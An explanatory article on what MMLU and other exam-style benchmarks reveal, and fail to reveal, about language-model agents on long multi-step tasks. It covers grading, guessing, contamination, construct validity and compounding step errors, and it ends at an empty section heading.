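# What exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU show about AI performance on long, multi-step tasks

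## What do exam-style tests and long-task tests ask a model to do?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same problems to different language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies) and compare the scores. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and people who buy or regulate AI read them as a sign of what the model can do.

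For several years, the most familiar benchmarks resembled school and university exams, with separate questions that each had a known right answer. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). People have also begun to give models work that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program, gathering material for a report, or sorting out a booking. In this work, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. How much we can learn about it from an exam score depends first on what each kind of test has the model do.

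### How an exam-style benchmark works

An exam-style benchmark is a set of separate multiple-choice or short-answer questions with fixed correct answers, and the model answers each question in one reply. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU in September 2020. The benchmark has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. A typical professional medicine question describes a man whose surgeon tied off several blood vessels in his neck while removing his thyroid. It gives three blood values from after the operation, and the model has to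 pick which of four vessels, if damaged, would explain them.

For each question, a program writes a prompt that names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, and then presents the new question, ending with the word "Answer:". When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, their program checked the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D and took the most likely letter as its answer. The score is the share of questions on which that letter matches the key, even if the model chose it for a bad reason. Blind guessing scores about 25%.

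After leading models all scored near the top of MMLU, researchers wrote harder exams. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, removed the easy and faulty MMLU questions, added new ones to reach 12,032, and raised the number of answer options to as many as ten. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, and skilled non-specialists with free use of the web score only 34%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice and the rest with short answers that must match a key exactly.

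An exam question can be "multi-step" too. The thyroid question takes several inferences, and many MMLU-Pro questions take more. Wang and colleagues therefore have the model write out its reasoning before it names a letter. A short search pattern then picks the letter out of the text, and if it finds none, the program chooses an option at random. But even on harder questions, all of the model's steps are inside a single reply, and it never acts on the outside world or has to deal with what happens next.

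### What changes when the model has to act

In a long-task benchmark, a model must take many actions that build on earlier ones, and its grade depends on the outcome. The model works as an *agent*, which means it acts through tools, sees the results and chooses its next action. A tool might be a web browser or a command that searches a mailbox.

A language model on its own produces only text, so other software, called the *harness*, turns that text into actions. The harness gives the model its tools, files and memory, along with the instruction and a description of each tool. The model writes a request, such as to open the calendar at a certain day. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. Each such round is a *step*, though steps vary in size because one harness may offer as a single command what another splits into five. The *task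 environment* is everything the actions can read or change, such as files, accounts and websites. These are usually copies inside a sealed-off computer, where a mistake does no harm. The *grader* is the procedure that decides whether the attempt succeeded.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent evaluates the model and its harness (also called a "scaffold") together. The same model may score higher in a better harness.

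### One errand, step by step

A constructed errand makes the difference concrete. On a Monday a user writes to her agent that her check-up at the clinic on Thursday clashes with a budget meeting, and that she would like the earliest other time that suits her. The agent can use her calendar, her mailbox and a web browser. A run that goes well might look like this:

1. The agent opens the calendar at Thursday and finds the check-up at 10:30, in the middle of a budget meeting that runs from 10:00 to 11:30.
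2. It searches the mailbox for the budget meeting and reads the whole thread. The last message adds a follow-up meeting next Tuesday at 9:30, which nobody has put in the calendar.
3. It finds the clinic's confirmation email, which contains the booking number and a note that the check-up includes a fasting blood test and has to be in the morning.
4. On the clinic's website it enters the booking number and opens the booking.
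5. It requests other times. The site offers next Tuesday at 9:00, next Wednesday at 15:00 and next Friday at 8:30.
6. It compares these with what it has found. Tuesday runs into the follow-up meeting and Wednesday's time is in the afternoon, which leaves Friday; the calendar shows that morning free.
7. It selects Friday and submits the form. The site cancels Thursday at once, and holds Friday for one hour until the patient confirms by email.
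8. It returns to the mailbox, opens the clinic's new message and follows the confirmation link.
9. It moves the calendar entry from Thursday to Friday.
10. It reloads the booking page, sees that Friday now stands as confirmed, reports to the user and stops.

An exam writer could turn this into a question: if a patient must have a fasting blood test in the morning, she has a meeting on Tuesday at 9:30, and the clinic has three free times, which should she take? The question is easy and covers only step 6. The exam writer has already done the first five steps for the model, including finding the follow-up meeting and leaving out everything else in the mailbox, and the question omits steps 7 to 10.

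Now suppose that at step 2 the agent reads only the first message of the thread. At step 6 it picks Tuesday, which is sensible given what it has read, and it carries out every later step correctly. The user ends up with a new clash. The agent's *step accuracy*, the share of single steps done correctly whether or not earlier steps were correct, is nine out of ten. But the attempt counts as a failure in the *task success rate*, which is the share of attempts that complete the whole task to the grader's standard.

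Anthropic's guide likewise warns that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound. But an agent has one advantage over an exam candidate because it sees the consequences of its actions. If it chooses Tuesday and then finds the missed message when it returns to the mailbox at step 8, it can go back to the website and choose again. A wrong calendar entry takes seconds to fix. A mistake at step 7 is harder to fix. If the agent overlooks the confirmation email, the user is left without an appointment, and another patient may take the Thursday slot as soon as the site releases it.

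| | Exam-style benchmark (MMLU) | Long-task benchmark (the errand) |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the needed information? | The question writer states the facts of the case; the model brings general knowledge from its training | The agent has to find it in the calendar, the mailbox and the website |
| Are the options listed? | Yes, four of them (short-answer exams list none) | The clinic lists its free times, but nothing lists the possible next actions |
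| Do steps depend on each other? | Not across questions: a wrong answer leaves the next question as it was | Yes: what the agent misses at step 2 decides what it books at step 7 |
| Can errors be repaired? | Only within the reply, before the model gives its answer | Often, if the agent notices in time; some actions are final |
| Who decides when to stop? | The format: one reply per question | The agent, within any limits on steps, time or money that the tester sets |
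| How does grading work? | A program compares the answer with a key | A grader inspects the state in which the agent has left things |

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven abilities and marks which of them each of 23 benchmarks requires. It marks MMLU as requiring two, following instructions and reasoning. SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to repair 500 real faults in public software projects, requires nine, including planning, calling tools and recovering from errors. Only two of the 19 benchmarks classed as non-agentic are marked for error recovery, and both are about programming. The marks are the researchers' judgement, not a measurement, but MMLU seems to give a model no opportunity to show that it can recover from a mistake it has already acted on.

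### Grading an errand

The grading described in the last row of the table takes a good deal of work. An agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader for the clinic errand would check the clinic's records for one confirmed booking, on Friday at 8:30, and none on Thursday. It would also check that the calendar agrees, and perhaps that the agent has changed nothing else. Somebody has to write each of those checks and decide in advance how to grade awkward cases, such as a run that makes the right booking but leaves the old calendar entry in place. That run fails under *all-or-nothing grading*, where a task passes only if every criterion is met.

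Software repair is unusually easy to check this way. The grader for SWE-bench Verified runs the project's own tests, and a repair passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. No such test exists for work such as a research report, so evaluators use human experts or a second language model that grades the result against a list of criteria. Anthropic advises evaluators to check the model's grades against human grades.

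Even a carefully written check can score a run incorrectly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in one agent benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's designers had in mind. Exam answer keys also contain errors, but a four-option question is easier to review because the reviewer doesn't have to recreate a booking system.

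Some tests combine features of both kinds. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has the agent browse the web and use tools, sometimes at length, but asks for a concise answer, as an exam would. APTBench, which Song and colleagues mention, converts records of agents at work into multiple-choice questions. A test's task and its marking method are separate design choices, even if certain tasks are usually paired with certain marking methods.

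### Why exams became the standard measure

Hendrycks and colleagues made MMLU multiple choice because that format is simple to score. They also considered having models write free text, but observed that it is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. Wang and colleagues say MMLU then became the de facto standard, and they credit its broad coverage and quality.

Exams are also easy to repeat, because the questions are the same on every run and anyone with access to the model can ask them. An agent test needs a working environment for each task, and Song and colleagues note that its results can change with the design of the harness, noise in the environment and outside services the task relies on. Since an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task, which multiplies the cost of testing.

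The bill is the plainest difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, Song and colleagues estimate the following costs per item:

| Benchmark | What one item is | Estimated cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One exam question | $0.006 |
| GPQA | One exam question | $0.009 |
| GAIA | One question that requires tools and browsing | $0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified | One software fault to repair | $1.19 |

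One software repair thus costs about as much as 200 MMLU questions. At these rates, running all 14,079 questions in MMLU's test set once would cost roughly $84, and running all 500 repairs once would cost roughly $595. These are estimates for one model at one set of prices, and a model that writes longer reasoning would cost more on every row. The estimates also leave out the work of setting up the tests. Song and colleagues rate that effort as low for MMLU, which needs only calls to the model, and high for all four of their agent benchmarks. They add that this effort leads research groups to test agents less often, or on only part of a benchmark.

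In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, describes automated benchmarks, which include exams and some agent tests, as common and particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, expects automated tests to be among the first that a new evaluator runs, because they scale well and treat different models consistently. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves agent tests largely to other documents because, it says, they raise further problems of method. The Network also warns that automating favours whatever a machine can readily score, so evaluators may end up measuring a convenient stand-in for the ability they care about.

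## What does an MMLU score measure, and what can be inferred from it?

MMLU's questions have stayed the same since 2020, so anyone can use them to compare six years of language models. The comparison takes some care, because a score reflects luck, clues in the answer options and mistakes in the answer key as well as what a model knows. Even without these distortions, the score would not establish what a model can do beyond answering exam questions.

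### From 44% to over 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues first ran MMLU on four sizes of GPT-3. The three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as blind guessing. The largest scored 43.9% overall, but its results varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. Ordinary people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, scored 34.5%.

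Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8% on MMLU, without having a group of experts take the test. They used the accuracy of a 95th-percentile candidate on each source exam (around 87% for the US medical licensing exam), and where they had no such number they made what they call an educated guess. The 89.8% therefore describes a hypothetical group with a top candidate for every subject, and probably no single person would reach it.

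GPT-3 seemed better at stating rules than at using them. It could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, brackets first, but it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it picked up facts more readily than procedures.

Scores then rose faster than forecasters had expected. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60% in December 2021 (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021), already above the 57.1% that a forecast had given for June 2022. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 listed 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. By mid-2024, several leading models scored about 88%. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), MMLU no longer distinguished the leading models once they consistently scored above 90%.

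This is *saturation*, which occurs when leading models score so near a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. Many other benchmarks are also saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) computed an index of how tightly the top scores cluster on 60 benchmarks, and according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. A saturated test may still be useful if evaluators look at more than the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) presents evidence that the written-out solutions to questions a model gets right still carry information about its ability on harder ones.

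Leading laboratories have begun to omit MMLU from their announcements. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic none for Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026. The latest published frontier scores, just above 90%, therefore come from slightly older models. The paper also notes that a missing score need not mean the test is saturated, since a developer may drop a benchmark to save money or to make a model look better. For Indian models, MMLU is still among the benchmarks with the strongest results.

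### How much of the score is luck?

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, with one chance in four each time. Its score *s* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75

| Who answered | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 12.7% |
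| GPT-3, largest version (2020) | 43.9% | 25.2% |
| Gopher (2021) | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 81.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% | 86.4% |
| A model that scores 90% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

Correcting for guessing doesn't change the models' ranking, but it widens the gaps between their scores by a third. The lowest scores fall the most, with GPT-3's dropping from 43.9% to about 25%. The correction assumes that every guess is blind. If a model can rule out two of the four options, it will guess right half the time, and the formula counts part of that success as knowledge.

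Shuffling the answer options provides a check on this simple model of guessing. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) gave credit only when a model chose the right answer in both the original order and a shuffled one. All ten models scored lower under this rule. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and the much smaller Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 51.7% to 38.0%.

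Most of these drops seem to come from ordinary guessing, because requiring two right answers lowers any score that includes lucky guesses. A blind guesser gets a question right twice in a row one time in sixteen. With that rate, the model above predicts that Llama-3-70B-Instruct should fall to 75.4% and Gemma to 39.6%, which is close to what Gupta and colleagues measured. Across their ten models, the formula leaves at most 3.6 points unexplained (for Falcon-40B-Instruct). The order of the options also has some influence, perhaps because more than 95% of the original questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, which shuffling destroys.

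The prompt also affects the score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-3.5 scored 63% when it saw only the question and 71% when the prompt began with five solved examples. That eight-point difference is larger than the gap between the leading models of 2024 and those of today that still have a score. At 90% on about 14,000 questions, sampling error is only about half a point in either direction, so a published lead of two points is rarely due to sampling error, but it may well come from a different prompt.

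### Clues in the options

Models can sometimes pick the correct answer without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks, including MMLU. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter.

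Part of this comes from comparing the options with one another. If three numbers are odd and one is even, a test-taker may suspect the even one. Models also sometimes inferred the missing question from the options, a skill the exam wasn't designed to measure. In one experiment on a school science benchmark, Balepur and colleagues had Llama-2 invent a question to fit the options and then answer it. They found 43 cases where the invented question had an answer among the options and the model chose the right one. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original.

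Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam where chance is 10%. The options in MMLU-Pro therefore contain stronger clues to the right answer, probably because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong options, which may differ in style from right answers written by people. These results show that the clues exist, but not how often a model relies on them when it can also read the question and may be able to answer without them.

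### Wrong keys and remembered questions

MMLU also contains mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. The estimate is based on *MMLU-Redux*, a sample of 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects, that fourteen experts checked by hand. The errors include unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no right answer or several, and wrong answer keys. Virology is the worst subject, with errors in 57% of its sampled questions. The key for one of them recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

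Such errors mostly lower the scores of good models. On the full virology sample, Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% and ranked sixteenth; on the sound questions alone, it scored 93% and tied for first among the ten models compared. A model with perfect knowledge would lose marks where the key is wrong but might still match it on questions that are merely unclear, so its score would probably be between 93.5% and 100%. Faulty questions could account for more than half of the ten points lost by a model that scores 90%. At that level, a difference of a point or two between models may depend more on how they handle faulty questions than on their knowledge.

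Researchers can also use faulty questions to look for *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model agrees with a wrong answer key, it may have seen the key. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic, which they took as possible evidence of memorisation.

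Contamination is likely, since students collected MMLU's questions from free websites and models train on text from the web. How much it adds to scores is harder to establish. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one of the wrong options in MMLU questions and asked the model to fill the gap. ChatGPT supplied the exact missing wording 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%, which would be hard to do without having seen the questions. But Balepur and colleagues gave their four open models questions with the options blanked out, so that only a remembered letter could help, and found no strong sign of memorisation. The two studies tested different models, and recognising a question is different from recalling the letter of its answer.

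The best recent measurement of how much memorization raises scores comes from medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if memory explained that entire difference, which is doubtful because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct, it would add only about two points to the best model's total. This estimate is rough, and the true effect could be larger because a model may remember questions it can't reconstruct. Still, the result suggests that strong models would score highly on questions they had never seen.

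Lucky guesses, clues in the options and contamination all raise scores, while faulty questions usually lower them. The format of the prompt and the order of the options can raise or lower them. These effects overlap, so they do not simply add up. For example, a model that has memorized a question does not need to guess the answer.

### Harder exams and free answers

MMLU-Pro addresses some of these problems, and it offers more answer options per question, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Wang and colleagues report that models score between 16 and 33 points lower on it than on MMLU, and that changes in the wording of the prompt move scores by about 2 points, compared with 4 or 5 on MMLU. They also found that letting a model reason in writing before it answers helps a good deal on MMLU-Pro but hardly at all on MMLU. This is one of the better reasons to think that MMLU mostly tests recall,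 since a longer chain of reasoning gains little when a question only requires a fact.

A more radical change is to remove the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the answer key. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with their medical questions, the average score of the twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Two models that Google had trained for medicine fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Chandak and colleagues saw drops of over 20 points on GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, where their best model scored 60%. The ranking of the models also changed. Several open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) fell, and some of OpenAI's small models rose.

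The difference overstates how much false knowledge the options had been hiding, because many exam questions make sense only with their options. "Which of the following is a risk factor?", for example, has dozens of correct answers without them. Chandak and colleagues therefore had people pick out the questions that have one clear answer even without options, and discarded more than half. Nananukul and Kejriwal put all 2,576 of their questions in the open form, so some of their 31-point drop probably comes from reasonable answers that didn't match the key. Still, the direction is the same in both studies, which matters in practice because a doctor or an agent rarely receives a list of four options with a guarantee that one of them is right.

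### The Paquin and Jain audit

Even if every question were sound and every answer honest, the MMLU score would be an average over 57 subjects, which leaves open what the average measures. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far. It uses *item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing, to analyse the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to 14,042 MMLU questions, roughly 14 million answers.

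A plain percentage counts every question the same. Item response theory instead estimates, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers, how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In the version that Paquin and Jain use, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and at two units above it has 88%. The difficulty estimates turned out to be very stable: when Paquin and Jain computed them separately from two random halves of the models, the two sets correlated at 0.992.

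Paquin and Jain then asked whether the same things make a question hard throughout the benchmark. They used MMLU's subject list to split it into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM, 3,153 questions) and everything else (10,889 questions). For each question, a program computed nine features of the text, such as how many logical operations the question chains together, how rare its words are, and how many of its words name a particular person, place or thing. They expected the STEM questions to depend more on reasoning and the others more on *retrieval* (recalling a fact).

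The STEM and non-STEM parts differed mainly in one respect. STEM questions with more named things tended to be harder, perhaps because each one adds a condition that the solution must meet. Outside STEM, the number of named things made no difference, and Paquin and Jain suggest that names there supply context that helps a model remember. Of the nine features, only this one still showed a contrast between the two parts under their strictest statistical test. They also fitted a statistical model with a separate ability for each part, and it predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability.

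Paquin and Jain conclude from this that MMLU mixes retrieval with reasoning and gives retrieval more weight, since 78% of the questions lie outside STEM. In their abstract they go further and write that the total score "primarily evaluates a model's factual retrieval capacity". Their results support the first claim better than the second. The two abilities correlate at 0.965, so a model strong in one is nearly always strong in the other, and the total describes most models quite well. The exceptions are models trained especially for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which do noticeably better in STEM than their total suggests. Paquin and Jain also classified questions as retrieval or reasoning by subject rather than individually. They acknowledge that this is imperfect, because college biology takes a lot of memory, while formal logic, which MMLU doesn't class as STEM, takes a lot of inference.

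Paquin and Jain report that if someone chose the 50 best models by total score for a STEM task, 22% of them would not be among the 50 best in STEM. But the average mismatch was about the same, 22.4%, when they drew random groups of 19 whole subjects, the number of subjects in STEM. The STEM figure may therefore reflect what happens whenever someone uses a broad average to choose for a narrower purpose.

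Guessing also exaggerated the tendency of stronger models to lose more accuracy than weak ones as the reasoning in a question grew deeper. A weak model that already scores 25% by guessing can't fall much further, so Paquin and Jain got a similar pattern even when they simulated models without this tendency. After they accounted for guessing, a small effect in the same direction remained.

The study has other limits. All 1,000 models are open-weight, and many are closely related because they come from 50 combinations of model family and size, so the results may not apply to the leading closed models. The nine text features explain under 4% of the differences in difficulty over the whole benchmark and about 7% within STEM. An overall test of whether the two parts follow the same pattern was borderline under the strictest method (p = 0.060). But the main contrast persisted when Paquin and Jain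 removed the questions that MMLU-Redux had marked as faulty, and again when they used only older models, which had less opportunity to be trained on the test. It seems reasonable to accept that MMLU doesn't measure only one thing, while remaining unsure how much that changes any particular model's ranking.

### Why a pass says more about a person

People usually want to infer a general ability from an MMLU score, such as skill in medicine or intelligence. Whether that inference is justified depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers or users claim it measures. Nobody can observe that ability, the "construct", directly. A typing test has high construct validity as a measure of typing speed but very little as a measure of literary talent, however precise it is.

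Chandak and colleagues argue that multiple choice reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests but has poor construct validity as a measure of a model's ability to produce answers. Frederick Kelly, who introduced the format in 1916, later raised a similar concern when he warned that such tests reduce learning to a search for shortcuts.

Exams work fairly well for people because a person's abilities tend to go together. Somebody who passes a medical licensing exam has spent years in classes and on wards. She can almost certainly also read a chart, remember what a patient told her yesterday, and notice an odd result and call the laboratory. The exam tests hardly any of these skills, but a pass is still good evidence of them. Among people who take the exam, those who know the material nearly always have the other skills too, and the medical school has checked many of them separately.

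We can't assume that a language model with exam knowledge also has the skills that usually accompany it in people. The model acquired its knowledge from text, which need not produce those skills, and a developer can improve the knowledge without improving them. GPT-3, for example, could recite the order of operations but had trouble with (1 + 1) × 2. A person who can recite the rule has generally practised it, so we would hardly think to check. Similarly, in the clinic errand, almost anyone who can work out that Friday is the right day can also be trusted to look in her own calendar first, but a model has to be tested on that separately.

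The exam provides much weaker evidence about the other skills in a model than in a human candidate. A model might still have all of them, or have some to a degree that no person does.

### The bar exam

The best-known case is the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400, which it placed at around the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored near the 10th. Newspapers repeated the figure widely, usually as a claim that GPT-4 had beaten nine out of ten lawyers.

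In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) examined which candidates GPT-4 was compared with when it was reported to have scored in the 90th percentile. They seem to have been February candidates, many of whom were retaking the exam after failing in July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile against a July group and at about the 62nd against first-time takers. Against candidates who passed, the group that goes on to become lawyers, he put it at roughly the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay marks, which had not come from the official grading procedure.

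GPT-4's answers are the same in all of these comparisons. A percentile depends as much on the comparison group as on the candidate, and changing the group moved GPT-4's percentile by about 40 points. The gap between its multiple-choice and essay results also fits what happens when researchers remove the answer options from other exams.

Even if the 90th percentile had been right, it wouldn't follow that GPT-4 could do the work of a good lawyer, because the licence also requires a law degree and, in most states, a review of the applicant's character. The exam does include a performance test in which the candidate gets a file of documents and writes, for example, a memo to a senior colleague. That is closer to legal work than a multiple-choice question is, but the candidate doesn't have to gather the documents or deal with a client whose story later changes.

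### What would count as general AI?

Arguments about exam scores often turn into arguments about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a term people define differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a profile of abilities, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU, so he is not opposed to exams in general.

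Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take their list of abilities from a long-standing psychological theory of human intelligence. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. They score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at a little under 60%. Both models do well in general knowledge and score zero for storing new long-term memories.

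Under this definition, an exam score counts directly, but only for a limited amount. MMLU mainly tests general knowledge, and partly reading and mathematics. A model could answer every question correctly and still lack ability in most of the other areas. Because each area counts for at most 10%, extra knowledge can't make up for a lack of memory.

If AGI is defined as a system that does most paid work well, an exam score is at most indirect evidence of it. The score is useful only to the extent that high scores go along with getting jobs done, which has to be measured on the jobs themselves. A system that did most paid work well would be an AGI even if it failed MMLU, though it's hard to imagine such a system. People can therefore agree completely about the scores and still disagree about whether AGI is near. One side may point to a knowledge test on which models now match specialists, while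 the other points to work that still needs a person to finish it.

"Humanity's Last Exam", which introduced a benchmark much harder than MMLU, argues that high accuracy on the benchmark would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research on its own or has general intelligence. The paper made this argument when the benchmark was released, before any model had done well on it.

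### The case for the exams

For several years, higher exam scores reflected real improvements in AI models. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, and it was better at other things too. It solved 67% of a set of short programming problems, against 48% for GPT-3.5, and people comparing the two models' answers to requests like their own preferred GPT-4's about 70% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, but few people who used both models would dispute that GPT-4 was better.

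Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical results support the same conclusion. They compared six pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points when the answer options were shown and 13.4 points when they were not, and the lead grew in every pair. The larger model was also less able than usual to reconstruct the questions that only it answered correctly. If larger models owed their better scores to clues and leaked questions, we would expect the opposite. In the Paquin and Jain audit, scores on the two halves of MMLU were highly correlated, which also suggests that models that improve on the exam tend to improve generally, at least on written questions.

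When one model scores 44% on MMLU and another scores 86%, the second is very likely better at a wide range of things. This inference holds because the gap is far larger than luck, prompts or faulty questions could produce, and because developers at the time were improving their models broadly, mostly with more data and computing power. Neither condition reliably holds among the leading models now. Their scores lie within a few points of each other, and developers now train for particular skills, such as programming or operating a computer, which can improve a great deal without changing the MMLU score.

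## How does high accuracy per step become low success over many steps?

In the clinic errand, one overlooked message spoiled the booking, although the agent carried out the other nine steps correctly. How often this happens depends on the agent's accuracy at each step and the number of steps in the task. The simplest model of that relationship is one line of algebra, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it about the future of language models.

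### The basic model

Suppose that a task has *n* steps and that the agent gets each one right with the same probability *p*, whatever happened at the other steps. Suppose also that it can't repair a mistake, so one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting the first two steps right is *p* × *p*, the chance of getting the first three right is *p* × *p* × *p*, and for the whole task

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

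An agent with 90% step accuracy would complete the ten-step errand only 35% of the time. At 99%, it would complete the errand 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only 36.6% of the time.

The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so the *horizon length*, the number of steps a model can complete at that success rate, is

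*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 36.6% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90.5% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon.

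### Two conclusions from one formula

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula in a debate at New York University in March 2023, and again in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), to argue that today's kind of language model is "doomed". A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun adds on his slide that nobody can fix this without a major redesign.

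LeCun was counting tokens, but the same algebra applies to an agent's steps, and it shows how an agent with high accuracy per step can still fail at long tasks. Agents with 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, but the second could complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the horizon formula as Proposition 1 and concludes from it that, when step accuracy *p* is close to 100%, a small gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon by about ln(2)/(1 − *p*)² times the gain. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35. A developer could double the horizon with each new model by raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. On a chart of step accuracy, progress would appear to be stalling,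 even though the length of the tasks was growing exponentially.

According to the formula, halving the error rate doubles the length of text a model can keep coherent. In an online discussion of LeCun's argument, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one of his supporters complains that this is a small gain from what would be an outstanding feat. Sinha and colleagues would count the same doubling as a success. They disagree about how hard it is to keep halving the error rate, which can't be determined from the formula.

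### Unequal steps and clustered errors

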